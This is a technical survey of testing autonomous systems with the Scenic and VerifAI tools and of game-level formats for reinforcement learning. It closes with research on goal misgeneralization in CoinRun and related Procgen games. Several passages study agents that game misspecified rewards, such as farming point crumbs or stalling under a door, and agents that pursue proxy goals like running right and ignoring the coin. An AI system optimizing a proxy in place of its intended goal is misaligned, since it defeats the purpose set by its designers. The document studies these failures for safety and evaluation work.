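The debugging example began with an image of a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, in which the network detected three cars. Fremont and colleagues wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, and generated 150 images from each. If precision stays low while a feature varies, that feature probably has little to do with the failure.

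| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Car model and color | 80.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Small changes in position, heading and color | 62.8% |
| Background, model and color | 61.3% |
| Any position and angle | 67.5% |
| Any position, same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| Position, but close to the camera | 53.1% |
| Position, but close and at the same apparent angle | 52.4% |
| Model, with the car close to the camera | 58.6% |

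The network detected the car incorrectly against almost any background. Varying the car's model raised precision only a little among cars close to the camera (from 53.1% to 58.6%), although model and color had at first seemed to matter most. With the viewing angle fixed, restricting cars to positions near the camera lowered precision from 58.9% to 52.4%. Allowing any angle, without restricting distance, raised it from 58.9% to 67.5%.

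The researchers therefore wrote a program for close cars of any model and used its images to replace 400 of the 4,000 training images. Precision on the ordinary test rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. A narrower program, which also required the shallow angle, raised precision to only 84.0%. The standard alternative, using 400 cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the misread image, lowered precision to 78.7%. These results suggest that a repair program should be much broader than the failure that prompted it. However, the paper gives no spread for these figures, and the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

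The same procedure suits a reinforcement learning agent once an engineer has found a failure. For example, if the mouse misses the cheese in one maze, the engineer could write one program that moves only the cheese and another that moves only the walls.

### Searching for failures with VerifAI

*Falsification* is an automated search for conditions under which a system breaks a stated rule. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced a toolkit that does this with Scenic programs. A sampler picks values for features such as the time of day or the color of a car. A simulator runs the scene, a monitor scores the result against the rule, and the toolkit records the failures in a table. Some samplers use the scores to choose the next values.

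In one example, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down car behind some traffic cones. It was supposed to change lanes once a neural network estimated that the cones were less than 15 meters away. The search found a failure that an engineer might not have thought to test for. When the broken-down car was orange, the network missed the cones, so the simulated car changed lanes too late and crashed.

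The rules are formulas in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applies the toolkit to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Many test runs started up to 8 meters away from it, so in those runs the aircraft had to come within 1.5 meters in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

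The monitor turns such a rule into a number, the *robustness* $\rho$, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. With $e(t)$ as the distance from the centerline, the two rules give

$$\rho_{\text{always}} = \min_{0 \le t \le 30} \big(1.5 - e(t)\big), \qquad \rho_{\text{eventually}} = \max_{0 \le s \le 10}\; \min_{s \le t \le 30} \big(1.5 - e(t)\big).$$

Under the first rule, an aircraft whose largest deviation is 1.2 meters scores 0.3, and one whose largest deviation is 4 meters scores −2.5. These scores help the search because they show which of two passing runs came closer to failing, which a pass/fail result would not.

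An ordinary Scenic program has a fixed distribution, so a search has nothing to adjust. Fremont and colleagues therefore added *external parameters* to the language. Writing `VerifaiRange(7, 10)` instead of `Range(7, 10)` lets VerifAI choose the value. Scenic gets all these values first, then samples the rest of the program as usual. If a requirement rules out the resulting scene, VerifAI's sampler receives a special value that marks the rejection.

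One way to choose the values is *cross-entropy* search, which starts from a prior distribution, runs a batch of simulations, shifts probability toward the values that led to failures, and repeats. The resulting distribution is concentrated on failures, and the engineer can also draw new training data from it without writing a special program.

### Why the share of failures is not a failure rate

A small calculation shows what this search does to the count of failures. Take a system that fails in 50% of early-morning runs and 5% of all others, and a program in which 10% of runs are in the early morning. The failure rate under the program is

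$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%.$$

About 53% of those failures happen in the early morning. If a simple search then sets the share of morning runs to 53%, 29% of the runs in its second batch fail. Of these failures, 92% happen in the morning, so the search raises the share of morning runs to 92%, and 46% of the third batch fails even though the system hasn't changed.

An engineer who has recorded both distributions can correct for the search's bias by weighting each run by its probability under the program divided by its probability under the search. In the third batch, a morning run counts for about 0.11 and any other run for about 10.9, which brings the estimate back to 9.5%. This works only if the search samples every kind of run that can fail, and the estimate becomes very noisy if it samples some kinds only rarely.

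It is easy to lose track of which distribution produced a test result. Dreossi and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning agent that balances a pole on a cart, varying the starting position, the angle, and the pole's mass and length. The agent failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. According to the paper's text, a search guided by the reward function chose the parameters, but according to the caption they were randomly sampled, and 3.8% is a failure rate only if the caption is right.

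Even without a guided search, the rate belongs to the program. Fremont and colleagues had a driving agent in CARLA turn right while another car ran a red light, and required a gap of more than 5 meters at all times. With uniformly random speeds and light timings, the agent broke the rule in about 21% of 2,000 runs on one map and 17% on another. But a car ran the red light in every run. If that happened at one real crossing in 10,000, this kind of failure would occur about twice in 100,000 crossings. (Whether the program's other probabilities match real traffic is a separate problem.)

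### Boeing's aircraft and Baidu's car

In the Boeing study, the researchers first sampled more than 4,000 runs at random, varying the starting position, clouds, rain and time of day. Boeing had not told them which images TaxiNet had been trained on, so they didn't know which conditions its training data lacked. TaxiNet met the 10-second rule in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

Plots of robustness against each feature showed where the system failed. It did badly in the early morning, and it veered off the runway near a point where another runway crossed and hid the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the images were bright. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they reran the afternoon scenes with shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic performance disappeared. They then gave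 the steering code the true position instead of the network's estimate. All the failing runs they had found now passed, so the fault lay in the network.

Retraining on the same number of images from the general program raised the share of successful runs to 82% and reduced runway departures to 3.9%. Choosing the training samples with a Halton sequence, which spreads them more evenly, gave 83% and 0.6%. These figures can be compared with the earlier ones because the test program was the same. The network still failed at the runway crossing, so the researchers gave that stretch a larger share of the next training set, as they had done with overlapping cars.

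In an industrial study, Fremont and colleagues also tested Apollo, Baidu's autonomous driving platform, in a simulator and on a real track.

### Driving rules with priorities

A single rule, such as keeping 5 meters away, leaves out most of what people want from a driver. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) pairs Scenic programs with 19 objectives, from avoiding pedestrians to keeping the ride comfortable, which it ranks in groups. By default, collision rules outrank staying on the correct side of the road, which outranks keeping a generous distance. Users can reorder the groups, for instance to let an ambulance drive against the traffic.

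The benchmark gives each run an error value. Each broken rule adds $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it, so breaking one rule adds more to the error than breaking all the lower ones together. The default ranking agreed with human preferences between pairs of trajectories about 81% of the time. That is close to the limit, since a typical annotator agreed with the majority about 84% of the time.

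A ranking of rules has no effect in a scene where the car can obey all of them. As in the mazes with the cheese in the corner, agents with different priorities can behave identically in such scenes. Chang and colleagues describe a real case in which a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car, which had to choose between hitting the rider and leaving its lane. Only conflicts like this reveal an agent's priorities, and they are rare in ordinary driving.

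The tests used 200 programs for common situations and 27 for near-accidents, which the researchers based on Californian collision reports. (The benchmark's documentation, ScenicRules' *Scenarios*, now lists 300 common programs.) The researchers chose the common programs so that every possible combination of maneuvers and positions was close to a selected one. For each program, a search algorithm drew 30 sets of parameters.

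The tested agents were a rule-based planner that follows a given path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Depending on the group of scenarios, the planner broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of runs and the trained policy in 93% to 98%. These rates are high partly because the rules include minor ones, such as comfort, and because the sampler was searching for violations. The kinds of failure are more informative. In one program, the tested car goes straight through a junction while an oncoming car turns left. With some parameters, the tested car failed to yield and crashed, and with others it avoided the crash by swerving off the drivable road.

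The choice of scenarios also affected which agent looked better. The trained policy had slightly higher average error values than the planner in common situations, but much lower values in near-accidents (0.25 against 0.47 when no pedestrians or cyclists were involved). This is only a rough comparison, because the search adapted to each agent separately.

### A toolchain for full driving software

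*VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) connected Scenic to Autoware, an open-source driving system that also runs on real vehicles. In the first experiment, cars approached a junction with blind corners. When the program placed the other cars anywhere on the approach, 10 of 25 runs were dangerously close calls. When it released them near the junction at the right moment, 20 of 25 were. The cars in the second program were also faster, averaging 11.5 meters per second instead of 7.5. The second program is better for finding close calls, but its higher rate is not evidence of how safe Autoware is.

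Their second experiment kept the distribution fixed and changed the system. Autoware crashed in 39 of 50 runs when it relied only on its own sensors, and in 20 of 50 when it also received the positions of hidden road users over a network. This difference reflects the extra information, although the positions came from the simulator, without the delays and errors of a real network.

Scenic generated each scene in less than 0.1 seconds, but simulating it took about 100 to 155 seconds. At 110 seconds per run, a million training episodes would take about three and a half years on one machine. Simulations this slow are suitable for testing a finished system, but reinforcement learning usually needs much faster ones.

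### Soccer as a training environment

Games often run fast enough for training, and Scenic can generate their levels directly. Scenic4RL does this for soccer. *Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Azad et al., 2021) argues that most simulators generate situations from preset layouts and give researchers little control over them. A Scenic program can instead set where the players and the ball start and how the players that the learner doesn't control behave. Researchers can also write a tactic as a policy that makes some random choices, and use it to speed up the learner's training.

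The environment distribution includes the other players' behavior as well as their positions. Suppose a scripted goalkeeper dives left on 60% of shots, whatever the shooter does, and the shooter scores whenever the ball goes the other way. Always shooting right scores 60% of the time, while mixing the two sides equally scores 50%, so the best policy is to shoot right every time. A human goalkeeper would soon notice this pattern and start diving right.

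If each episode has only one shot, picking the goalkeeper's favorite side at random for each episode would not train the shooter to be less predictable. Every policy would score 50% of the time, including one that always shoots right. For predictability to lower the shooter's scoring rate, the scenario needs a goalkeeper who reacts to the shooter's earlier shots, and episodes long enough for those reactions to affect the results.

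## Describing game levels and rules in a text file

A Scenic program for soccer can place the players and script their tactics, but the rules of soccer come from the game engine. Several text formats for small grid-based games also put the rules in the file, so a designer can edit one line to change what counts as winning or what kills the player.

The formats are easiest to compare on a single task, in which a mouse must reach a piece of cheese without meeting a cat that moves at random.

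### Collision rules in VGDL

VGDL dates from 2013. A VGDL game consists of one file with the rules and another with a level, as described in *Planning from Video Game Descriptions* (Vellido, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2021). The rules below adapt an example from *Compiling VGDL into Causal Models* (Jiwatode, Rosenhahn and Dockhorn, 2026).

```
SpriteSet
    mouse  > MovingAvatar
    wall   > Immovable
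    cheese > Immovable
    cat    > RandomNPC
InteractionSet
    mouse wall   > stepBack
    cheese mouse > killSprite scoreChange=1
    mouse cat    > killSprite
TerminationSet
    SpriteCounter stype=cheese limit=0 win=True
    SpriteCounter stype=mouse  limit=0 win=False
LevelMapping
    M > mouse
    w > wall
    c > cheese
    k > cat
```

The sprite set lists the kinds of object and gives each one a built-in class. The player controls the `MovingAvatar`, and a `RandomNPC` moves at random. The interaction set lists what happens when two objects collide, and the first object named is the one affected. So the third interaction removes the mouse, not the cat. The termination set ends the game with a win when no cheese is left and with a loss when no mouse is left. The level mapping assigns a character to each kind of object, and the level file is then a drawing:

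```
wwwww
wMkcw
wwwww
```

The score and the win are in different places. A collision adds to the score through `scoreChange`, while winning depends on the termination set. Suppose the designer adds crumbs that are worth a point each and keep reappearing. If the training code uses the score as the reward, the agent may do best by eating crumbs and leaving the cheese alone, much like the boat that circles for points. (The original example has no score changes, so the training code would have to reward the win itself.)

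The engine decides how each built-in class moves, but collisions have no effect unless a rule gives them one. The rules above stop the mouse at walls but not the cat, so the cat walks through them. The cat stands between the mouse and the cheese in a corridor one square wide, so the level is comfortably winnable only because the mouse can wait for the cat to leave through a wall. With the extra line `cat wall > stepBack`, the mouse could get past only if the two happened to trade squares in the same step.

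Randomness comes from classes such as `RandomNPC`. Each level file specifies a fixed map, so the distribution of layouts depends on how the training code chooses among the files.

Researchers have written more than 100 VGDL games for GVGAI (General Video Game AI), a competition and software framework in which programs play games they haven't seen before. In *General Video Game Rule Generation* (2019), Khalifa, Green and colleagues added a contest for programs that receive a fixed level and write new interactions and termination conditions for it. One of their sample generators makes a randomly moving character either deadly to the player or prey worth a point, with equal probability. Unlike a maze generator, which varies the layout but keeps the goal, this generator changes what the player should do on the same map.

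Another of their generators evolves rules and prefers games that reward skill. It has a strong, a medium and a random player try each game, and gives each a score $O$ based mostly on its win rate. The main factor in a game's rating is

$$(O_{\text{strong}} - O_{\text{medium}})\,(O_{\text{medium}} - O_{\text{random}}).$$

With scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the strong player gets 0.1 and the random player 0.9, both differences are negative and the product is again 0.16. Taken literally, the formula rates a game where skill lowers the score as highly as one that requires skill. Khalifa and colleagues found that this generator produced very diverse rules of uneven quality.

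### Rewriting tiles in PuzzleScript

PuzzleScript, which the game designer Stephen Lavelle published in 2013, has no built-in classes of behavior. Its rules describe how patterns of neighboring squares change from one turn to the next. Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleJAX*, give the one rule that makes up the box-pushing game Sokoban:

```
[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]
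```

If the player is moving toward a crate in the next square, the crate moves in the same direction. The engine expands the rule into four versions, one per direction.

Apart from the drawings of the objects and the maps, the mouse game needs these sections:

```
COLLISIONLAYERS
Background
Cheese
Mouse, Cat, Wall

RULES
[ stationary Cat ] -> [ randomDir Cat ]
[ > Mouse | Cat ] -> restart
[ > Cat | Mouse ] -> restart

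WINCONDITIONS
Some Mouse on Cheese
```

A separate legend would identify the mouse as the player. Objects in the same collision layer cannot share a square, so the mouse can stand on the cheese but not on the cat or a wall. The first rule gives the cat a random direction. It includes `stationary` because the engine repeats each rule until the rule has no further effect, and without that word the engine could keep redrawing the direction. The other two rules restart the level if the mouse moves into the cat or the cat into the mouse.

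The order of the rules matters. If the author moved the first rule to the end, the cat would get its direction after the engine had checked for a catch. The collision layer would then keep the cat out of the mouse's square, so the cat could never catch the mouse. An agent would only have to learn not to walk into the cat.

The win condition can also be wrong. Suppose the cat removes the mouse instead of restarting the level, and the author writes `All Mouse on Cheese` instead of `Some Mouse on Cheese`. The condition is trivially true when there are no mice, so an engine that checks it literally would count the mouse's removal as a win.

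If the mouse and the cat both try to enter the same empty square, which one gets it depends on the order in which the engine scans the map. A level and its mirror image can therefore play out differently. The rules can include random choices, but each map is fixed, as in VGDL.

### PuzzleScript on graphics processors

The original PuzzleScript engine runs in JavaScript and is slow to control from Python, the usual language for reinforcement learning. Earle and colleagues wrote two new versions, one in C++ and one in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for graphics processors. Both read ordinary PuzzleScript files.

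JAX needs arrays of fixed size, so a level becomes a stack of grids of zeros and ones. Some grids mark where each kind of object is, and others mark which way something is pushing it. The program can then check the whole map for a rule's pattern at once. Rules still have to run one after another, and some repeat, so the compiled program is a set of nested loops. Earle and colleagues generate separate code for every rule in advance, which slows compilation but speeds up play.

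With random moves, the new versions ran 2 to 16 times faster than the JavaScript engine, typically about 10 times. JAX did best on games with few rules, while C++ was competitive on games with many rules. Training may speed up by less because the agent's neural network also takes time to compute.

The researchers collected over 26,000 game files and kept the latest version of each game. To check that the rules had been translated correctly, they used search to find solutions in the original engine and replayed them in the new ones. Most games passed in JAX and over 99% in C++. Games with random rules, such as the mouse game, could fail this test even if the translation were perfect, because the original and new engines draw different random numbers.

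Earle and colleagues then compared several kinds of player on a small selection of games:

- *Search.* Breadth-first search, which tries all sequences of moves in order of length, solved every level in half of the games within a limit of one million positions. It struggled where the player can change almost any square on the map.
- *Reinforcement learning.* The agents had partial success. They did well in games with short solutions and often got stuck when they first had to move away from the target.
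- *Language models.* Most did poorly. OpenAI's o3-mini won every run of Slidings, a game about sliding boulders onto targets, and half of its Sokoban runs. DeepSeek-R1 won 91% of its Slidings runs, but its win rate in the other games was 25% or less.

The comparison favors search, which could try moves in a perfect copy of the game and undo them. The language models played at most 100 moves per attempt, with no record of earlier moves and no way to undo them. The models named here also date from early 2025 or before, and Earle and colleagues note that the results need updating. The results are therefore weak evidence about what current models can do.

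The learning agents' difficulties have more to do with how the task was specified. Their reward at each step was the change in an estimated distance to winning, which the software derives from the win condition. In Atlas Shrank, the player has to stack boulders into stairs to reach a door. Agents walked to the spot directly below the door and stayed there. Earle and colleagues describe this as a local optimum that random exploration almost never escapes.

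In some levels, standing there could even be the best policy under such a reward. Suppose the agent is 3 squares below the door. To get in, it must walk 10 squares away (−1 each), spend 40 steps building stairs with no net change in distance, and then cover the 13 squares to the door (+1 each). With the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers report, the detour is worth

$$-\sum_{t=0}^{9} 0.99^t + \sum_{t=50}^{62} 0.99^t \approx -9.6 + 7.4 = -2.2,$$

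which is less than the zero the agent gets by staying put. Unless winning earns a separate bonus, a correct win condition has become a misspecified reward.

### Griddly

Griddly, a fast engine for grid games, uses YAML, a common text format for structured data. Many programming languages can read YAML, so other programs can generate or edit Griddly games without a special parser. *GriddlyJS* (Bamford, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the three sections of a Griddly file. `Environment` contains general settings such as the observations, `Objects` lists the things in the game and their variables, and `Actions` contains the local rules, including the rewards.

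In one of their games, for example, a player who uses the action `do` on a tree gets one piece of wood, and grass replaces the tree. The same rule gives a reward of 1 if the player has never collected wood before. A reader can see in one place the effect, the reward, and the condition that prevents the player from earning a point for every tree. In the mouse game, the rule for the mouse entering the cheese's square would contain the reward.

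Griddly has built-in pathfinding, so a cat that hunts the mouse needs little extra code, though the engine then determines the cat's route. Random layouts come from a level generator configured in the file or from a Python function that returns maps as text.

GriddlyJS adds an editor that runs in a web browser. Bamford and colleagues used it to draw 100 levels in about eight hours for a game in which the player gathers materials and builds tools and bridges to reach a cherry tree. They trained an agent on randomly generated levels. Throughout training, it solved a much larger share of random levels than of the hand-drawn ones. The format can express both kinds of level equally well, but the random generator was extremely unlikely to produce levels like the hand-drawn ones.

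### NetHack's level files

NetHack has hundreds of monsters and objects and detailed rules for how they interact. Its developers created the des-file format to describe the game's special levels. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) made this format available for reinforcement learning. MiniHack turns a des-file, or a short Python program that generates one, into a training environment.

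A des-file describes a level's terrain and contents. A level designer can use over 580 types of monster without programming them, but cannot change how they fight or move. When Samvelyan and colleagues recreated levels from MiniGrid, a simpler set of grid tasks, they couldn't exactly reproduce a task with colored keys and doors, because keys and doors have no colors in NetHack. Doors also sometimes failed to open, unlike in the original tasks.

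There are two kinds of des-file. In a MAZE-type file, the author draws a map and then adds objects to it. In a ROOM-type file, the author lists rooms and can leave their sizes and positions to chance:

```
LEVEL: "mouse"
ROOM: "ordinary", lit, random, random, random {
  STAIR: random, down
  MONSTER: random, random
}
ROOM: "ordinary", lit, random, random, random {
}
RANDOM_CORRIDORS
```

The stairs down replace the cheese here. The last command connects the rooms with random corridors, and without it the agent may be unable to get from one room to the other. The file doesn't specify a starting point, so the agent may start beside the monster. MiniHack's tutorial *des-file format* recommends MAZE-type files for controlling where the agent starts.

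Another single command, `MAZEWALK`, carves a random maze. According to NetHackWiki's *des-file format*, the maze normally has no loops, so there is only one route between any two points, and an agent can't go around a monster that blocks it. According to the same page, if the author's own maps leave more than a tenth of the level uncovered, NetHack also adds traps, items and deadly minotaurs to the maze, even if the author only asked for corridors.

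Des-files have several commands for randomness, and the odds some of them produce are easy to misjudge. One example rolls two dice and adds a monster if the total is below 7. The monster appears in about 42% of levels, because 15 of the 36 possible outcomes are below 7. Readers may expect 50% because 7 is the average roll.

The reward is defined in separate Python code. By default, the agent gets 1 for reaching the stairs down and 0 otherwise, so it isn't penalized for dying. The RewardManager component can reward other events instead, such as eating an apple, and set which ones end the episode. In one example, the events are eating an apple and wielding a dagger. According to the accompanying text, all events are required by default, so the agent has to do both to end the episode, although a comment in the code suggests that either is enough.

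In 2021, Samvelyan and colleagues trained three standard agents on these tasks, two of them with bonuses for exploration. All three solved a key-and-door task in a 5×5 room, but none solved it in a 15×15 room. None got any reward in the hardest river-crossing task, which included monsters and lava. These baselines use older algorithms, so they don't show what newer ones can do.

### How many levels are in one file?

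MiniHack's *Description files* gives a complete file for a room with 11 columns and 9 rows. These lines place the apple, the monster, the stairs and the agent (two variables have new names here):

```
$center = selection: fillrect (5,5,8,8)
OBJECT: ('%', "apple"), rndcoord($center)
$foe = monster: { 'L','N','H','O','D','T' }
SHUFFLE: $foe
$corner = { (10,8), (0,8), (10,0) }
SHUFFLE: $corner
MONSTER: $foe[0], $corner[0], hostile
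STAIR: $corner[2], down
BRANCH: (0,0,0,0), (1,1,1,1)
```

Earlier lines in the file set the terrain. One command turns 33% of the floor into clouds, which block the view. The next turns 25% of the remaining floor, or about 17% of the room (0.67 × 0.25), into trees, which also block movement. Two more commands clear winding paths from corner to corner so trees can't cut off the stairs. `BRANCH` puts the agent in the top left corner.

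If both paths happen to run straight, they take up 21 of the 99 squares. Setting aside two more corner squares, which may hold the stairs, leaves 76 squares that can each be floor, cloud or tree. That gives $3^{76} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{36}$ terrains. The monster and the stairs go in two of three corners (6 arrangements), the monster comes from one of 6 classes, and the apple lies on one of 16 squares. The file can therefore produce at least

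$$1.8 \times 10^{36} \times 6 \times 6 \times 16 \approx 10^{39}$$

levels, even before the engine picks a specific monster from the class.

Yet the stairs appear in only three corners of the room. An agent trained for 50 million episodes would almost certainly never see the same level twice, but it would see the stairs in each of those corners about 17 million times. The file contains no explicit rule that the goal is always in a corner, but an agent could learn to visit the corners in turn without learning to look for stairs elsewhere. A level with the stairs in the middle of the room would be a distinguishing level for this agent.

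The shuffled list also links the monster's position to the goal's. At first, the stairs are equally likely to be in any of the three corners. Once the agent sees the monster in one corner, the chance that the stairs are in each of the other two rises to one half.

The apple's location also has a hidden pattern. It is always in the lower right part of the room, although the documentation describes it as a random square in the center and the variable is called `$center`. Columns and rows are numbered from 0, so the middle of the room is (5,4), but the apple's region covers columns 5 to 8 and rows 5 to 8, down to the bottom edge.

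Moving the stairs to a random square would remove the corner pattern but might make some levels unsolvable, because the cleared paths only connect corners. The author could instead pick a square for the stairs first and then clear a path to it.

### Choosing a format

| Format | What the author writes | What the engine decides | Where chance enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGDL | Kinds of object, collisions, score, winning, fixed maps | How each built-in class moves | Randomly moving classes, choice of map |
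| PuzzleScript | Tile patterns, winning, fixed maps | Ties between moving objects | Random rules, choice of map |
| Griddly | Objects, local rules, rewards, maps | Pathfinding, drawing of observations | Level generator, Python code |
| Des-file | Terrain, objects, monsters | Combat, monster behavior, details left random | Commands in the file, then the game itself |

A few lines of a MiniHack des-file are enough to vary the layout within complicated but fixed rules. VGDL, PuzzleScript and Griddly are better for varying the rules as well. VGDL is short and readable as long as the game fits the built-in classes. PuzzleScript can express stranger mechanics, but a reader has to follow the order of the rules to know what they do. Griddly suits experiments that need many levels, fast simulation or several agents, though rich game mechanics take more work than in MiniHack, which already has them.

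Speed comparisons are rough. In 2021, Samvelyan and colleagues estimated that MiniHack was 16 times faster than a standard Atari emulator and about 10% faster than Procgen. They put Griddly at about 10 times the speed of MiniHack for simple games, but said it was unclear how much complex rules would slow it down. GVGAI is slower because of its Java implementation. Earle and colleagues compared their PuzzleScript engines only with the original one, so their figures can't be ranked against the others.

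According to NetHackWiki, NetHack 5.0.0 replaced des-files and their compiler with Lua, a general-purpose programming language. MiniHack depends on the old compiler, so moving it to the new version would require translating its levels into Lua and rewriting the Python tool that generates des-files. Staying with the old version is reasonable for research because new results remain comparable with old ones, but levels written for the new version won't load. Lua would also allow more elaborate generators, whose regularities may be harder to find by reading than those in a short des-file.

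### What caused the win?

A program can translate a VGDL file into other forms because the file lists the game's rules explicitly. Vellido and colleagues translated VGDL games into planning problems so that general planning software could search for a winning sequence of actions. Their translation leaves out randomness, and the agent makes a new plan when the game departs from the current plan.

Jiwatode and colleagues' compiler produces a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give each quantity in terms of its direct causes. The quantities include each object's position and whether it still exists. The player's actions, the random draws and the initial layout come from outside the model. For the mouse game, one equation removes the cheese at step $t+1$ if the mouse was on it at step $t$. Another determines whether the game is won:

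$$\text{Win}^{t+1} = \mathbf{1}\left[\text{number of cheeses}^{\,t+1} \le 0\right].$$

The model shows which things can affect which others. The position of the walls appears in the equation for the mouse's position but not the cat's, which reveals that a rule about cats and walls is missing.

Readers can also use the equations to work out what would happen after a change, such as moving the cheese out of its usual corner. The mouse wins only if it reaches the cheese, and no equation includes corners, so reaching the empty corner would not win the game. Readers could not learn this from records of training games alone if the cheese was always in the corner.

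Finally, one can ask what would have happened in a particular game if the player had acted differently but chance had been the same. In the corridor with the mouse, the cat and the cheese in a row, the mouse stayed still, the cat happened to step left, and the mouse died. If the mouse had stepped right instead, it would have traded squares with the cat. The equations only check whether two objects are in the same place, so the mouse would have survived and reached the cheese one step later.

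This last answer is correct for the real game only if the engine also ignores objects that pass through each other. Jiwatode and colleagues acknowledge that the model will be wrong wherever the software differs from the VGDL description. They also expect complicated physics to need approximations, and have not yet tested whether the models help agents learn. The model covers the game but not the agent's policy, so finding out whether a trained mouse seeks the cheese or the corner still requires running the agent on a level where the cheese is not in the corner.

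## Finding cues that the level generator ties to the goal

Moving the cheese out of the corner is easy once someone suspects that the agent is relying on the corner, but with an ordinary level generator, it is often not obvious which cue to suspect. The goal may always be in the same place because that made the code simpler, and the designer may never have thought of its position as a choice.

The best-known example is CoinRun, a simple running and jumping game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, created it to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't trained on. The agent starts at the far left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a single coin at the far right. The generator draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles. The coin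 stays at the end whatever the difficulty. This is convenient, because any level that the agent can cross is then solvable, whereas a randomly placed coin might be out of reach. (The stairs in the MiniHack room were always in a corner for a similar reason, since the cleared paths only connected corners.)

This convenience makes position a false cue. Every level has the coin at its right-hand end, by the wall that closes it off, so position predicts the reward perfectly. Testing on new levels from the same generator doesn't reveal the problem. Agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels in the original CoinRun study collected the coin in about 98% of new levels, but an agent that only tries to reach the right-hand end could do just as well.

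CoinRun later became part of Procgen. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, describe the generators for its 16 games. These generally place things uniformly at random among the valid positions, but several of them keep the goal in a fixed relation to something else:

| Game | What stays fixed | Possible proxy goal | A level that separates the two |
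|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the far right | Go right | Coin halfway along |
| Ninja | The mushroom is at the end of the level | Go to the end | Mushroom on a side ledge |
| Climber | The last platform always has a star | Go to the top | Last platform without a star |
| Jumper | An on-screen compass points to the carrot | Follow the compass | Compass that points elsewhere |

Apart from the one for CoinRun, these proxy goals are guesses from the descriptions of the generators, and agents may not learn them.

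### Four games with changed levels

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on altered versions of Procgen games, by default on 100,000 levels per game. They then tested the CoinRun agent on levels where the coin had been moved from the end to a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Similarly, a mouse trained with its cheese always in the upper right corner generally went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

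The test with the yellow gem and the red line involved a different kind of tie, between the goal's color and its shape. In training, the goal was always a yellow line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on position but could rely on either color or shape. In the test, the agent preferred the gem in 89% of 102 runs. The count excludes runs in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, because those do not show which object it was heading for.

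In the fourth game, the agent walks through a maze that contains keys and chests. Each key opens one chest and is then used up, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key let the agent open one more chest, and collecting keys was nearly as good a goal as opening chests. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless, and fetching them only delayed the reward.

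The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner. The cue here was the ratio of keys to chests rather than the position of any one object, and the proxy goal of collecting keys was a step toward the real goal of opening chests.

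Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell a wrong goal from lost skill, and tried it on scripted paths in a small grid world. They calculated how probable each path would be if it came from an "agent" heading for some square, or from a "device" reacting mechanically to the type of cell in front of it. For a path that led straight to the goal's old position, the agent explanation had a probability of 99.99%, the same as for a path to the actual goal. For a path that wandered at random because the starting point had moved, that probability was about 7%. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In CoinRun, they instead counted how often the agent reached the end without the coin and how often it died or got stuck.

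### Heading right or heading for the wall

The CoinRun agent may have learned to go right, or to head for the tall wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

The researchers used PPO, which trains an *actor* and a *critic* together. The actor chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and PPO uses these estimates to judge the actor's choices. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the passable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept going.

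So the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, while the actor had learned to go right, even though the two share most of their network. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

Neither component needed the coin to do well in training. The coin lay at the end of a route that the agent was taking anyway, so seeing it never changed the best action. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, and suggests that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, a tool that searches the trained network for the intended goal would not find it.

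The evidence is slightly mixed on whether the coin has any effect, but any effect is small. An agent running for the right-hand end will sometimes hit a randomly placed coin on the way. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by counting how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, which suggests a weak attraction to the coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

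### How much the coin has to move

Shah and colleagues trained their agent on the first 99,999,999 levels from the generator, about a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used. It still ran to the end. The extra levels had new platforms, crates and enemies, but the coin's position never changed, and that was the only variable that could separate the two goals.

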